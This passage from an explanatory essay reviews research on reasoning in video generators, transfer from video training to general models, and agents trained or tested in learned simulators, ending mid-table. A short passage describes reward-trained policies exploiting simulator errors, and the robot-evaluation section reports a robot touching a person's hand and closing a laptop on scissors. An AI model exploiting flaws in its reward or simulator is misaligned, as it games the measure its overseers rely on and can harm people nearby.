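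In a maze with only one way out, the network has to use the walls to find the right path, and after training it often does. This is more informative than the ball example, where random noise could decide where the ball stopped because either ending was fine. Solving the maze takes a modest kind of search, which seems to happen inside the video network.

When the researchers replaced one frame with noise at every step, the score fell only a little. This is good evidence against a literal chain of frames, because if each frame had built on the one before, ruining one should have spoiled all the later ones. Replacing all the frames with noise at a single step cut the score from 0.685 to below 0.3, with the largest effect around steps 20 to 30. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the noise erases everything the program has produced up to that point. A generator that makes its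 frames one after another might work differently from Wan.

If the solution forms across denoising steps, the analogy with chain-of-thought is weaker than the name implies. A language model can write more when a problem is harder, but a video generator usually takes a fixed number of steps, so it does the same amount of work per frame on a maze with 50 turnings as on one with five. That may be part of why video generators do so badly on long problems.

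### Learning from examples

Like people, language models can sometimes learn a task from an example when an instruction isn't enough. Learning from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) report in *Video models are in-context learners* that Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 can do it too.

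To be sure that the task was new, they invented a rule for changing colours:

$$r'=255-b,\qquad g'=g,\qquad b'=(r+128)\bmod 256$$

Here $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the amounts of red, green and blue in a pixel, from 0 to 255, and "mod 256" means the count starts again at 0 after 255. A pixel of (200, 100, 50) becomes (205, 100, 72). When the prompt described the rule in words and gave no example, Omni's result was about as far from the correct picture as the untouched original. The researchers tried 32 prompt layouts on images. Adding one example reduced the error in 31 of them, and four examples gave a lower error than one in 28 layouts.

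A finished picture without the original helped nearly as much as a matched pair. Nobody could work out the rule from a finished picture alone, so much of the first improvement probably came from learning what the colours should look like overall. The further gains from extra examples are better evidence that Omni inferred something about the rule itself.

Examples also helped with ordinary vision tasks, such as marking a person's joints. On reasoning tasks, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Five examples reduced Omni's errors on mazes, but the improvement on 50 VBVR-Pro puzzles was too small to distinguish from chance. Extra examples sometimes made Seedance worse. One reason is that the models blend elements of several examples into the answer.

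On the colour task, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that picking the best of many videos helps more when the prompt contains more examples. But they picked the best video by comparing the videos with the correct answer, which a user with a real problem doesn't have. Ten eight-second videos would also cost about $13 at the $9.64 a minute they quote for Omni 1.1.

It is unclear whether a model trained only on video would learn from examples like this, because Omni is multimodal and its ability may have come from training on language. An answer would be useful because in-context learning is the part of this evidence most directly relevant to unfamiliar tasks.

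### What kind of reasoning this is

Wiedemer and his colleagues also tested a video generator, Veo 3, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same mazes. Given the mazes as text, Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes and worse on nine-by-nine ones. Given pictures of the mazes, Gemini generally struggled. They see this as an advantage of solving a visual problem in a visual medium. Part of the advantage may come from reading the maze rather than planning the route, since Gemini did much better when given text instead of a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also old now, and a current language model can write a short program that solves a text maze of any size.

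The reasoning researchers have found in video generators is spatial. It works best when the problem is short and the first frame shows everything needed to solve it, as with a small maze or the missing half of a symmetrical pattern. The experiments on Wan suggest that some of this reasoning happens in the video network itself, and that training on some puzzles improves it on others too. That supports a limited version of the claim that video models solve problems by themselves. The ability that matters most for general intelligence is solving a long, unfamiliar problem by legal steps, without a language model's help or training on similar puzzles, and there is much less evidence for that. The generators tested so far have mostly failed on problems that need many steps, and when they seemed to succeed, the video often showed them breaking the rules.

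## Whether training on video improves a general model

A video generator that fails at long puzzles could still help improve a general model. Hassabis says that Google's video models feed back into its foundation models. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

To show that training on video improves a model's other abilities, one team has to train two models that differ only in their video data. Comparing finished products isn't enough, because they also differ in size, other training data and much else. Most multimodal projects also start from a finished language model, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the new data from the abilities the model already had. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Beyond Language Modeling* by training their own models from scratch.

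### A language model with and without video

Their standard model is a transformer that uses 1.5 billion parameters for each token and takes in text and video frames as one sequence. It learns to predict the next token of text, as a language model does, and to remove noise from frames by flow matching, as a video generator does. Unlike Wan, it generates one frame after another. Training minimises the sum of the two errors, with the visual error counted three times:

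$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vision}}$$

The researchers trained the baseline model only on web text, using 520 billion tokens. They trained the other models on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images, or a mixture that included video labelled with actions. They kept one video frame per second, at 256 tokens per frame, so 520 billion tokens of video is about 64 years of footage.

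They measured language ability by perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the test. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 13 has a perplexity of 13. Lower perplexity is better.

Adding video made very little difference. The model with video did slightly better than the text-only baseline on held-out web text of the kind the models had trained on, but slightly worse on a collection of notes that resembled the training text less. Performance on unfamiliar material matters more for general intelligence, so together the results count slightly against adding video.

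Training on captioned images hurt the model's language ability more than training on video did. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused this, rather than the images, because captions are written differently from ordinary web text. The types of captions that differed most from the web text also raised perplexity the most.

These models were all trained on the same amount of text, but the ones with visual data processed twice as many tokens in total, so training them took roughly twice the computing power. The comparison is fair for a laboratory that has run out of good text, since it can add video and lose almost nothing in language. If chips are the constraint, the better comparison is with a text-only model trained with as much computing power as the models with visual data, and it would probably have had the lowest perplexity of all.

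In a separate set of runs, Tong and colleagues compared text-only and multimodal models at a budget of 10²¹ arithmetic operations. An ordinary multimodal transformer reached a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for its text-only counterpart. With a mixture-of-experts design, which has many small sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, the multimodal model did slightly worse, at 12.3 against 12.0. These differences are small and point in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence that multimodal training either helps or harms performance on text.

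### Text helps vision more than vision helps text

Tong and colleagues also trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of images. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the pictures the models generated, while adding images to a fixed amount of text hardly changed perplexity. The extra text may have helped partly because the picture tests require images that match a written prompt, which gives an advantage to models that are better at understanding text.

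Alibaba's Qwen team found the same asymmetry in a larger model that takes in text, images, audio and video. For the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the team trained three models of matching size: one on text, one on text and visual data, and one on text, visual and audio data. Mixing the data did not reduce language ability, and text substantially improved performance on vision and audio. But the team saw no measurable gain in language ability from the visual or audio data.

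The asymmetry also appears later in training. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) describes giving Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an earlier model of the same kind, extra training in reasoning on text alone. Its average score on audio-visual reasoning rose to about two points above the score of a version trained on real audio and video, and the text-only training needed less computing. The model lost some of its perceptual ability, but a smaller amount of audio-visual training could restore it.

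This evidence fits Brockman's view that text models can reach AGI better than it fits Hassabis's. But perplexity is a poor test of the best argument for video, which is that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world. Knowledge that rarely appears in text can do little to help a model predict text. If a model learned from video exactly how a wet plate slips out of a hand, its perplexity would hardly change. A fair test would use tasks where such knowledge matters.

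### Where video did help

One such task is answering questions about pictures. Tong and colleagues trained models on 20 billion tokens of practice questions plus 80 billion tokens of either unlabelled video, captioned images or plain text. Each mixture beat a model trained on 100 billion tokens of practice questions alone. Video helped even without captions, which is encouraging, but plain text helped too, so the experiment is better evidence for varied training than for anything special about video.

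The full-sized models showed a similar benefit. After the same further training on picture questions, the models already trained on visual data did better than the text-only baseline. This is less surprising, because the baseline had no earlier training on pictures.

Video's clearest advantage was in navigation. The model predicts the next view from a robot's camera using four recent views and a movement written as numbers. To plan a route to a place shown in a photograph, a program runs the model on 120 sequences of eight movements, then averages the five sequences whose predicted final views look most like the photograph. The researchers measure how far the planned path strays from the one a real robot took.

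Tong and colleagues started with 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings and compared adding 50 billion more tokens of various kinds. Ordinary video reduced the error most, more than additional navigation recordings did. In another experiment, with 200 billion tokens in total, the model did about as well with 1% navigation data as with much larger shares. V-JEPA 2 likewise needed only 62 hours of robot recordings after training on internet video.

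This is real transfer from unlabelled footage to a task that requires predicting the results of actions. But the transfer is between visual tasks, and the plans cover only two seconds.

### Why a larger model would need ever more visual data

The same paper contains a calculation that matters to any laboratory deciding how to divide its chips. Training a transformer takes computing in proportion to the number of parameters $N$ times the number of training tokens $D$. For a given budget $C$, a laboratory can train a big model on a little data or a small model on a lot. Tong and colleagues trained models of many sizes at several budgets, found the best size for each budget, and fitted two power laws:

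$$N\propto C^{a},\qquad D\propto C^{b},\qquad a+b=1$$

For language, $a$ was 0.47 and $b$ was 0.53, so the best model size and the best amount of data grow at nearly the same rate. For vision, $a$ was 0.37 and $b$ was 0.63, so most of any extra budget should go to data.

To compare the two at the same model size, we can eliminate $C$. The first law gives $C\propto N^{1/a}$, and putting this into the second gives $D\propto N^{b/a}$. The exponent $b/a$ is 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13, for language and 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70, for vision. The ratio between the two data requirements therefore grows as

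$$\frac{D_{\text{vision}}}{D_{\text{language}}}\propto N^{1.70-1.13}=N^{0.57}$$

If a model grows from 1 billion parameters to 100 billion, the best ratio of visual to text tokens rises by a factor of $100^{0.57}$, or about 14. At 1 trillion parameters the factor is $1000^{0.57}$, or about 51. So if a 1-billion-parameter model did best with one visual token per text token, a 1-trillion-parameter model would do best with 51. Tong and colleagues conclude that this would take more data and computing than laboratories now use to pretrain language models. A laboratory that builds one model for both vision and language would have to leave its vision undertrained or put far more into language training than it needs to.

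The figure of 51 is sensitive to small errors in the exponents, because it extrapolates a long way from small models. If vision's exponents were 0.39 and 0.61 instead of 0.37 and 0.63, the factor at 1 trillion parameters would be about 20. The researchers also measured visual error on captioned pictures, and video could well have different exponents, since consecutive frames are usually very similar.

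The architecture matters at least as much. With a mixture of experts, the exponents were 0.41 and 0.59 for language and 0.36 and 0.64 for vision. By the same derivation, the ratio grows as about $N^{0.34}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters used for each token. Increasing $N$ from 1 billion to 1 trillion raises the ratio about 10-fold. Many leading language models use this design, so the problem is probably milder for them than the headline figure suggests.

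The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Baidu trained from scratch to understand and generate text, images, video and audio. The model's existence shows that joint training is practical at this scale, but not whether training on video made the model better at anything else.

### How much this says about large video generators

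Tong and colleagues' experiments are the best available on this question, but their models are not comparable to Sora or Veo. With 1.5 billion active parameters and no training after the first stage, the models are too weak for demanding reasoning tests, which is one reason to measure perplexity instead. An ability that appears only in much larger models would not have shown up in these experiments.

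One frame a second is also too slow to capture much of physics. A cup that slides off a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so one frame might show it on the table and the next might show it in pieces. Wan's tokens cover the motion in between, but Wan uses 75,600 of them for about five seconds of video, against 1,280 in these experiments. Training on denser video would take more computing power, and it might or might not teach the model more physics.

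Tong and colleagues also used unusual latents. Instead of an autoencoder like Wan's, they mainly used a frozen copy of SigLIP 2, an existing encoder trained on pictures paired with text. Its latents represent what is in a picture and leave out much of the fine detail. The model therefore began with visual concepts that came partly from language, and it learned to predict something closer to LeCun's abstract encodings than to pixels. LeCun is a co-author of the paper.

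When the researchers used more conventional latents instead, text perplexity stayed about the same, but the models were worse at answering questions about images and at generating them. The paper's gains from visual training therefore come partly from a good choice of what to predict, and a conventional video generator is unlikely to provide them in full.

### Whether learning to generate improves understanding

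A model can learn from video without generating any, so evidence that visual data helps does not show that generating it helps. Researchers have studied the effect of generation mostly with unified multimodal models, which both understand and generate text and images or video. Nearly all the experiments use still images, because training on video is more expensive.

Generation could help in two ways. Learning to draw might improve what a model knows, so that it answers better even when it draws nothing. Or a model might draw a picture while working on a problem, as a person sketches a diagram, and then use the picture. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, separate the two by comparing a unified model $U$ with its base model $B$, the understanding-only model from which its developers built it:

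$$\Delta_{\text{training}}=P_{\text{direct}}(U)-P(B),\qquad \Delta_{\text{drawing}}=P_{\text{draw}}(U)-P_{\text{direct}}(U)$$

$P$ is the share of questions a model gets right. The subscripts show whether the unified model answers directly or draws first. If the base model scores 60% and the unified model scores 57% without drawing and 55% with it, then training lowered the score by 3 points and drawing lowered it by another 2.

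Wen and colleagues tested more than 30 models on about 3,000 questions chosen because drawing should help, such as geometry problems and physical puzzles. The unified models still generally did worse than their base models when answering directly. They did better on some kinds of question, especially those about spatial relations and visual illusions.

The general decline doesn't prove that learning to generate images harms understanding. Developers also changed each unified model's training data and often its architecture, and any further training can make a model forget things. Isolating the effect of generation requires holding these other factors constant.

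Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, did this in September. They started each model from the same small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and fed it raw pixels, so that no ready-made vision encoder could confuse the results. They then trained some models only to understand images, some only to generate them, and some to do both, using three architectures:

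| Architecture | Training | Reading text and charts | Spatial and detailed questions | Matching a picture to its prompt | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of layers for everything | Separate | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.1 |
| One set of layers for everything | Joint | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.9 |
| Own branch for all images | Separate | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.7 |
| Own branch for all images | Joint | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 8.0 |
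| Own branch only for images being generated | Joint | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.9 |

When text and images shared all their layers, joint training slightly improved understanding but made the generated images worse. It improved the images but worsened understanding when images had their own branch. A study that tested only one design could therefore have supported either side, depending on the design, which may be why earlier studies disagreed so much.

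Giving a separate branch only to the images being generated avoided the trade-off. The model with this architecture scored well, but that doesn't show that generation raised its scores, because Wu and colleagues also added an image-repair task to its training and don't report separately trained versions of it in the same comparison.

They also trained probes on the activations of the networks with shared layers. Joint training made it easier for the probes to identify an object's type, outline and distance. GenCeption's results were consistent with this. But the better internal representations raised scores on the test questions by only about a point.

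In Tong and colleagues' models, text and image generation competed during training. When they used a rule that adjusts the weights of the two errors during training, the generated pictures matched their prompts better, but text perplexity rose from 15.06 to 15.36. Separate layers for text and images reduced the conflict, and a mixture of experts reduced it further. The model used nearly the same experts for images whether it was describing a picture or generating one. A network can evidently use much of the same machinery for both tasks, as supporters of unified models hope, although this doesn't guarantee that practice at one improves the other.

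### Drawing before answering

In tests by Wen and colleagues, unified models typically scored lower when they drew pictures while answering, even though the researchers let each model try both a single drawing and a series of drawings and counted whichever did better. Drawing helped mainly in spatial problems and in puzzles that take several rounds.

In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. Wiedemer had earlier led the paper that called Veo 3 a reasoner. The new tests include folding paper and a version of the game Rush Hour, in which the player has to get a red car out of a crowded car park. The cars stand at odd angles so that a model can't easily turn the picture into a grid. People got over 60% right at the hardest level of the car park test. Google's Gemini 3, reasoning in text, did about as well as people who had five to ten seconds.

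Versions of Gemini that drew pictures as they reasoned generally did no better than those that used only text, and often did worse. Two video generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, never beat chance on the car park task, even though the researchers ignored small visual errors. One attempt with Veo 3.1 cost $3.20, more than 60,000 times as much as a text answer from Gemini 2.5, which performed about as well.

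The text models could do the necessary reasoning. When the researchers wrote out the position, size and angle of every car as numbers, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved the puzzles about as well as people did from the picture. Replacing the models' own drawings with correct ones raised the scores on every task, so bad drawings were part of the problem. But in the folding tasks, even correct drawings only brought the unified models back up to the level of their text-only counterparts, which suggests that the unified models can't make good use of a correct drawing.

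These models are now about a year old, but *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) found the same weakness in newer ones. The study tested unified models on six kinds of planning puzzle at three levels of difficulty. Drawing helped somewhat on easy puzzles, but the benefit mostly disappeared on harder ones, a pattern that an average over all levels would have hidden.

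The aid that worked best was having the model redraw the puzzle with a grid and coordinates on top, then reason in text. When the researchers supplied a correct grid, Qwen3.5-9B, which can read images but not draw them, solved 90% of the easy mazes, compared with 25% without one. Most of the open unified models still scored close to zero with the same correct grid, so understanding the picture was a bigger obstacle for them than producing it. Since a few lines of code can draw a grid, a language model that can program may not need an image generator for this kind of help.

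Zhu and colleagues also found a flaw in some earlier evidence for step-by-step drawing. In the usual procedure, the model chooses a move, receives a new picture and chooses again, until it has made as many moves as the shortest solution requires. This reveals the solution's length, so the model never has to work out when it has finished. When the researchers removed this hint, drawing every step was less reliable than drawing one good aid at the start. They report that several earlier evaluations, including UniG2U-Bench, used this procedure, so the hint may explain part of the benefit that Wen and colleagues saw in puzzles with several rounds.

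Pictures may still help a model think. The model that alternated between sentences and pictures on the VBVR puzzles did much worse when it could draw only one picture, but its developers had trained it on thousands of worked solutions in pictures. Zeller and colleagues think that most models will need such training before they can use their own drawings. If they are right, developers would have to spend extra resources teaching this skill, because training on images or video alone wouldn't provide it.

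### Mathematics, code and abstract reasoning

Nobody appears to have trained general models with and without video, using the same total computing, and compared them on mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, an October 2026 survey by Wu, Luo and colleagues, still lists measurable synergy between understanding and generating video as an open challenge. Google trains both Gemini and Veo and could run the comparison, but it has not publicly reported one.

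The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* comes closest to testing whether training on video improves language ability as a whole. It compared matched models and found no measurable gain. But the models were trained to interpret visual data, not generate it, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of video from that of images and sound.

For mathematics, the nearest evidence comes from the September study by Wu and colleagues. They trained one model to solve geometry problems and another to do the same while also learning to draw and edit geometric diagrams. To check whether the extra diagrams alone made the difference, they trained another model to describe those diagrams in words:

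| Training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems only | 59.9 | 72.4 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| Problems and describing diagrams | 63.6 | 73.9 | 59.1 | 73.6 |
| Problems and drawing diagrams | 65.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 74.3 |

Drawing beat describing on three of the four tests, including the two broader mathematics tests, MathVerse and MathVista. This is good evidence that learning to generate something can improve reasoning about it, because the data were the same and only the task changed. Drawing probably helped because drawing a triangle with given angles requires the same knowledge as solving for one of them. Footage of a street has much less in common with a geometry problem, so we can't assume that training on video would have a similar effect.

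The same study also tested SVG, a narrow kind of programming in which the code draws a picture from shapes. A model that learned both to write the code for a picture and to draw the picture from the code did slightly better at writing the code, scoring 81.7 instead of 80.6. It also correctly answered more questions about what a piece of code would draw.

Learning to generate views of a scene also improved spatial reasoning. Some of the training tasks resembled video prediction, such as working out what a camera would see after a given movement, or filling in the missing middle frame of five. The model trained on both generation and questions beat the one trained only on questions in eight of nine tests, with an average score of 59.0 compared with 57.2. However, it could also draw on more than three million extra training examples, and for this task no comparison model learned from those examples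 in words.

The best-known test of abstract reasoning is ARC-AGI, which Chollet designed around his idea that intelligence means learning new skills efficiently. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *From Generation to Generalization* (2025) tested a video generator on these puzzles and reported results far below the best available, though the generator had never trained on anything like them.

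Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, then compared a video generator, CogVideoX1.5-5B, with a language model of similar size, Qwen3-4B. They froze both networks and trained small add-ons on the same examples. The video generator received each example as a short clip that showed the first grid and then switched to the second. Its text input was the same for every puzzle, so no hidden language model could have supplied the answer. The language model received the grids as lists of numbers.

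With two attempts per puzzle, the video generator solved 16.75% and the language model 8%. The video generator also did better at four of five games, including Sudoku, and in some route-finding tests it needed a tenth as many examples. The language model did better at chess, probably because its training text included a lot about the game. In a single attempt at each ARC-AGI puzzle, the video generator solved 12.5%. Among commercial language models of the time, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, at 21% each, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9% and Google's Gemini 1.5 solved 8%.

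The format probably accounts for some of the gap. Two squares that touch vertically in a picture can be far apart in a list of numbers, so the language model had to reconstruct a layout that the video generator received directly. The study also didn't test a copy of the video network without video training, so it can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the architecture. The video generator's better results on grid puzzles may mean it learned something the small language model lacks, but both are specialized models, and nobody has yet shown that a general model would learn the same thing by training on the same footage.

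## Whether learned simulators produce more capable agents

Even if video adds little to a language model's knowledge, it might still help an agent act. The agent could practise inside a learned simulator, where mistakes do no damage. Engineers could test a policy in the simulator before running it on a real robot. They could also turn a pretrained video model itself into a policy, which researchers call a world action model.

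### Practising in an imagined Minecraft

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built an agent called Dreamer 4 that plays the video game Minecraft. A player starts with nothing, gathers wood, makes tools, mines stone and iron with them, and finally digs for diamonds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes for this, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never touched the game itself during training. The training has three stages:

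1. One network learns to compress frames into latents. A transformer then learns to predict the next latent from the earlier ones and the player's actions, with a variant of flow matching.
2. The researchers add outputs to the transformer that predict what a human player with a given task would do next, and what reward would follow.
3. The policy plays on from a recorded moment inside the transformer's predictions. Training makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected, but keeps the policy close to human play.

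An imagined clip is far too short to reach a diamond, so the agent also learns to estimate the reward still to come after the clip ends. In simplified form, it values a clip of $H$ steps at

$$R=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^H V_H,\qquad \gamma=0.997$$

- $r_k$ is the predicted reward at step $k$.
- $V_H$ is the estimate of all later reward, made at the end of the clip.
- $\gamma$ discounts rewards that are further away. A reward 231 steps off, about 12 seconds of play, counts half.

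If a clip ends with the agent holding an axe beside a tree, the agent has received no reward yet, but $V_H$ is high.

The researchers then had Dreamer 4 play 1,000 real, hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. For comparison, they trained Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model, to imitate the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

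Seven diamonds in 1,000 games is a modest success, and the researchers had given the agent the order of the intermediate tasks, so it didn't have to work out that diamonds require iron. Live practice had already produced better results. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every copy of the earlier Dreamer 3 discovered diamonds by playing the game, without human recordings, although it had simpler controls for making tools. Dreamer 4's achievement is learning without live practice, which matters more for robots than for Minecraft.

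In a less famous experiment from the same work, Hafner and colleagues trained copies of the world model on all the footage but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. On two measures of image accuracy, a model given actions for 100 hours gained 85% and 100% of the benefit of having them all. A model given actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape still predicted their effects fairly well in two very different-looking regions that it had seen only in video without action labels. A model can apparently learn much of how a world works by watching, then learn what the controls do from few examples, as V-JEPA 2 also did.

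### Practising in Genie's worlds

Dreamer 4 plays only one game, but in *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of Gemini to follow instructions in many three-dimensional games, then had it practise in worlds that Genie 3 generated. One Gemini model sets a task, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. SIMA 2 attempts the task, another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts.

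SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes and improved on nearly every task there, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, in natural scenes where it hadn't practised. This result is the most direct support so far for Google's claim that Genie is a step towards AGI, though the team calls it preliminary.

The tasks mostly involved navigation, and a model rather than a person judged success. The natural scenes also came from Genie 3, so the experiment doesn't show that the practice helped outside Genie 3's worlds. The same procedure also worked in ASKA, a conventional game new to SIMA 2, where the agent went from passing fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks to passing all of them. Genie's advantage over such games is variety, since a laboratory can describe a thousand new places far more easily than it can program them. Nobody has yet compared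 practice in generated worlds with the same amount of practice in ordinary games.

By September 2026, the company Shengshu had combined practice and control in a robot system called Motus2. 机器之心's *世界模型到底是什么？* (2026) describes a single network that proposes several movements, predicts the result of each and estimates which comes closest to the goal. The robot's successes and failures then become training data. Motus2 learned from about 130,000 hours of first-person human recordings and a little over 100 hours of robot data, but its tests so far mostly cover particular robots and tasks.

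### Why long rollouts go wrong

Practice is useful only while the simulator stays accurate. As an illustration with invented probabilities, suppose each predicted step is valid with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The chance that all $n$ steps are valid is $p^n$:

| Chance that each step is valid | 100 steps | 1,200 steps (a minute at 20 frames a second) | 24,000 steps (a diamond in Minecraft) |
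|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | under 0.001% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 30% | practically 0 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 89% | 9% |

A simulator that gets each frame right 99.9% of the time will usually run for five seconds without an error, but will usually make one within a minute. This helps explain why agents such as Dreamer 4 practise in short simulated clips and estimate the rewards that would come later.

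Real errors don't follow the formula exactly. A wrong frame becomes the input for the next prediction, so one mistake makes others more likely. But many mistakes are harmless, such as a cloud in the wrong place. Designers can also make a model less sensitive to its own mistakes. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the frames it has already generated, so that small flaws in them matter less. It also predicts the clean latent instead of the velocity used in ordinary flow matching, because small errors in the velocity build up over a long video.

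Memory is another limit. Dreamer 4's world model retains only the last 9.6 seconds, so anything a player last saw before then may look different when they return to it. Even so, people playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall. In the best earlier Minecraft model, players could complete only five, partly because it kept adding structures they hadn't built.

Some errors have nothing to do with length. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACWM-Phys*, trained a video model separately on eight simulated set-ups, then changed one thing in each. The model received the first frame and the full list of actions and generated the whole clip at once, so it never had to build on its own earlier output. The table gives the average squared error on the parts of the picture that move, multiplied by 1,000:

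| Set-up | What changed | Error in training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Stacking cubes | Target position | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Pouring water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Reaching with a two-part arm | Goal area | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Pushing sand | Number of grains | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Moving cloth | Size of cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Moving a seven-joint robot arm | Range of goals | 13.5 | 53.8 |
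| Pushing rope | Length of rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |

Xue and colleagues emphasise the robot arm and the cloth, where the error grew most in absolute terms. The rope had the largest relative increase, with error rising to nearly five times its starting level. Xue and colleagues conclude that the model still relies heavily on visual patterns instead of fully learning the physics, and Kang and colleagues concluded much the same for colliding shapes. In some clips with unfamiliar amounts of water, part of the water disappeared. However, these were small models that started from random weights, with only the compression network taken from Wan. A large pretrained video generator might handle a longer rope better.

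Errors like these do more harm in training than a viewer might expect, because a policy trained to maximize reward will also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If spilled water vanishes in the simulator, a robot can learn that spilling has no consequences.

### Testing a robot in generated video

Testing is less demanding, because a finished policy isn't being rewarded for exploiting the simulator. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 for this, after training it further on robot recordings. A test runs as follows:

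1. Engineers photograph a scene with the robot's four cameras, or edit the photograph to add something new.
2. The policy receives the pictures and an instruction, and outputs its next movements.
3. Veo generates what the cameras would see as the robot makes those movements.
4. The policy receives the generated frames and chooses again, until eight seconds have passed.
5. A person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

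The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked eight versions of a policy accurately. It predicted success rates that were too low, but underestimating every policy equally doesn't change which one ranks highest. An engineer deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to sell would need accurate success rates.

They also changed the scenes in four ways: a different background, a small extra toy, a large extra toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would hurt performance the most and the toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but if it rests on only those four conditions, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. Policies were also hardest to compare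 on unfamiliar objects, because they all did badly and their results differed little.

The simulator was more impressive at finding dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to shut it. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. Veo still has trouble simulating small objects and contact, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

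In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, introduced a world model that it built on Genie 3. The model generates camera images and lidar readings (laser measurements of distance) so that engineers can test the driving software on events too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a tornado. Its value as a test depends on whether cars that do well in it also do well on the road. Realistic images don't establish that, so Waymo would need comparisons like the ones made for Veo.

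World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, builds simulations from real places. *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (World Labs, 2026) describes capturing a robot, its surroundings and the objects it handles, then reconstructing them as an interactive world. In one demonstration, a real and a simulated robot packed a box with the same sequence of movements and no corrections along the way, and the objects' movements closely matched. This approach offers less variety than Genie but matches a particular room better.

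Testing helps developers choose between versions of a policy sooner, but it doesn't by itself make a policy better. The policies Google DeepMind tested were built on a vision-language model. A laboratory could therefore believe that language models are the route to general intelligence and still want a good video simulator.

### Turning a video generator into a policy

Most general-purpose robot policies start from a vision-language model, which has learned to connect pictures with words, and then learn to output movements. A world action model starts from a video generator instead. Nvidia's DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) present in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, uses the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. It generates a short stretch of future video together with the movements that would produce it:

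$$p(v,a\mid h,c)=p(v\mid h,c)\;p(a\mid v,h)$$

- $v$ is the future video, and $a$ is the robot's movements.
- $h$ is what the robot has seen so far, with the position of its joints.
- $c$ is the instruction, such as "untie the shoelace".

The first factor generates a video of the shoelace coming undone, as a video generator already does. The second predicts which movements would make the robot's arms follow that video. One network learns both by removing noise from the video and the movements together.

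After each short stretch, DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with real ones from the cameras, so errors in the video can't build up from one stretch to the next. In the earlier illustration, where each step has a 0.99 chance of staying valid, a ten-step stretch stays valid 90% of the time. A bad stretch can still make the task fail, for example if the robot drops the cup.

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two leading vision-language policies, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, in rooms and with objects that none of them had trained on. A task was unfamiliar if the training data lacked that movement with that type of object, so folding socks counted as unfamiliar to a robot that had practised only on shirts. "Progress" gives credit for partly finished tasks:

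| Test | DreamZero | Best vision-language policy |
|---|---|---|
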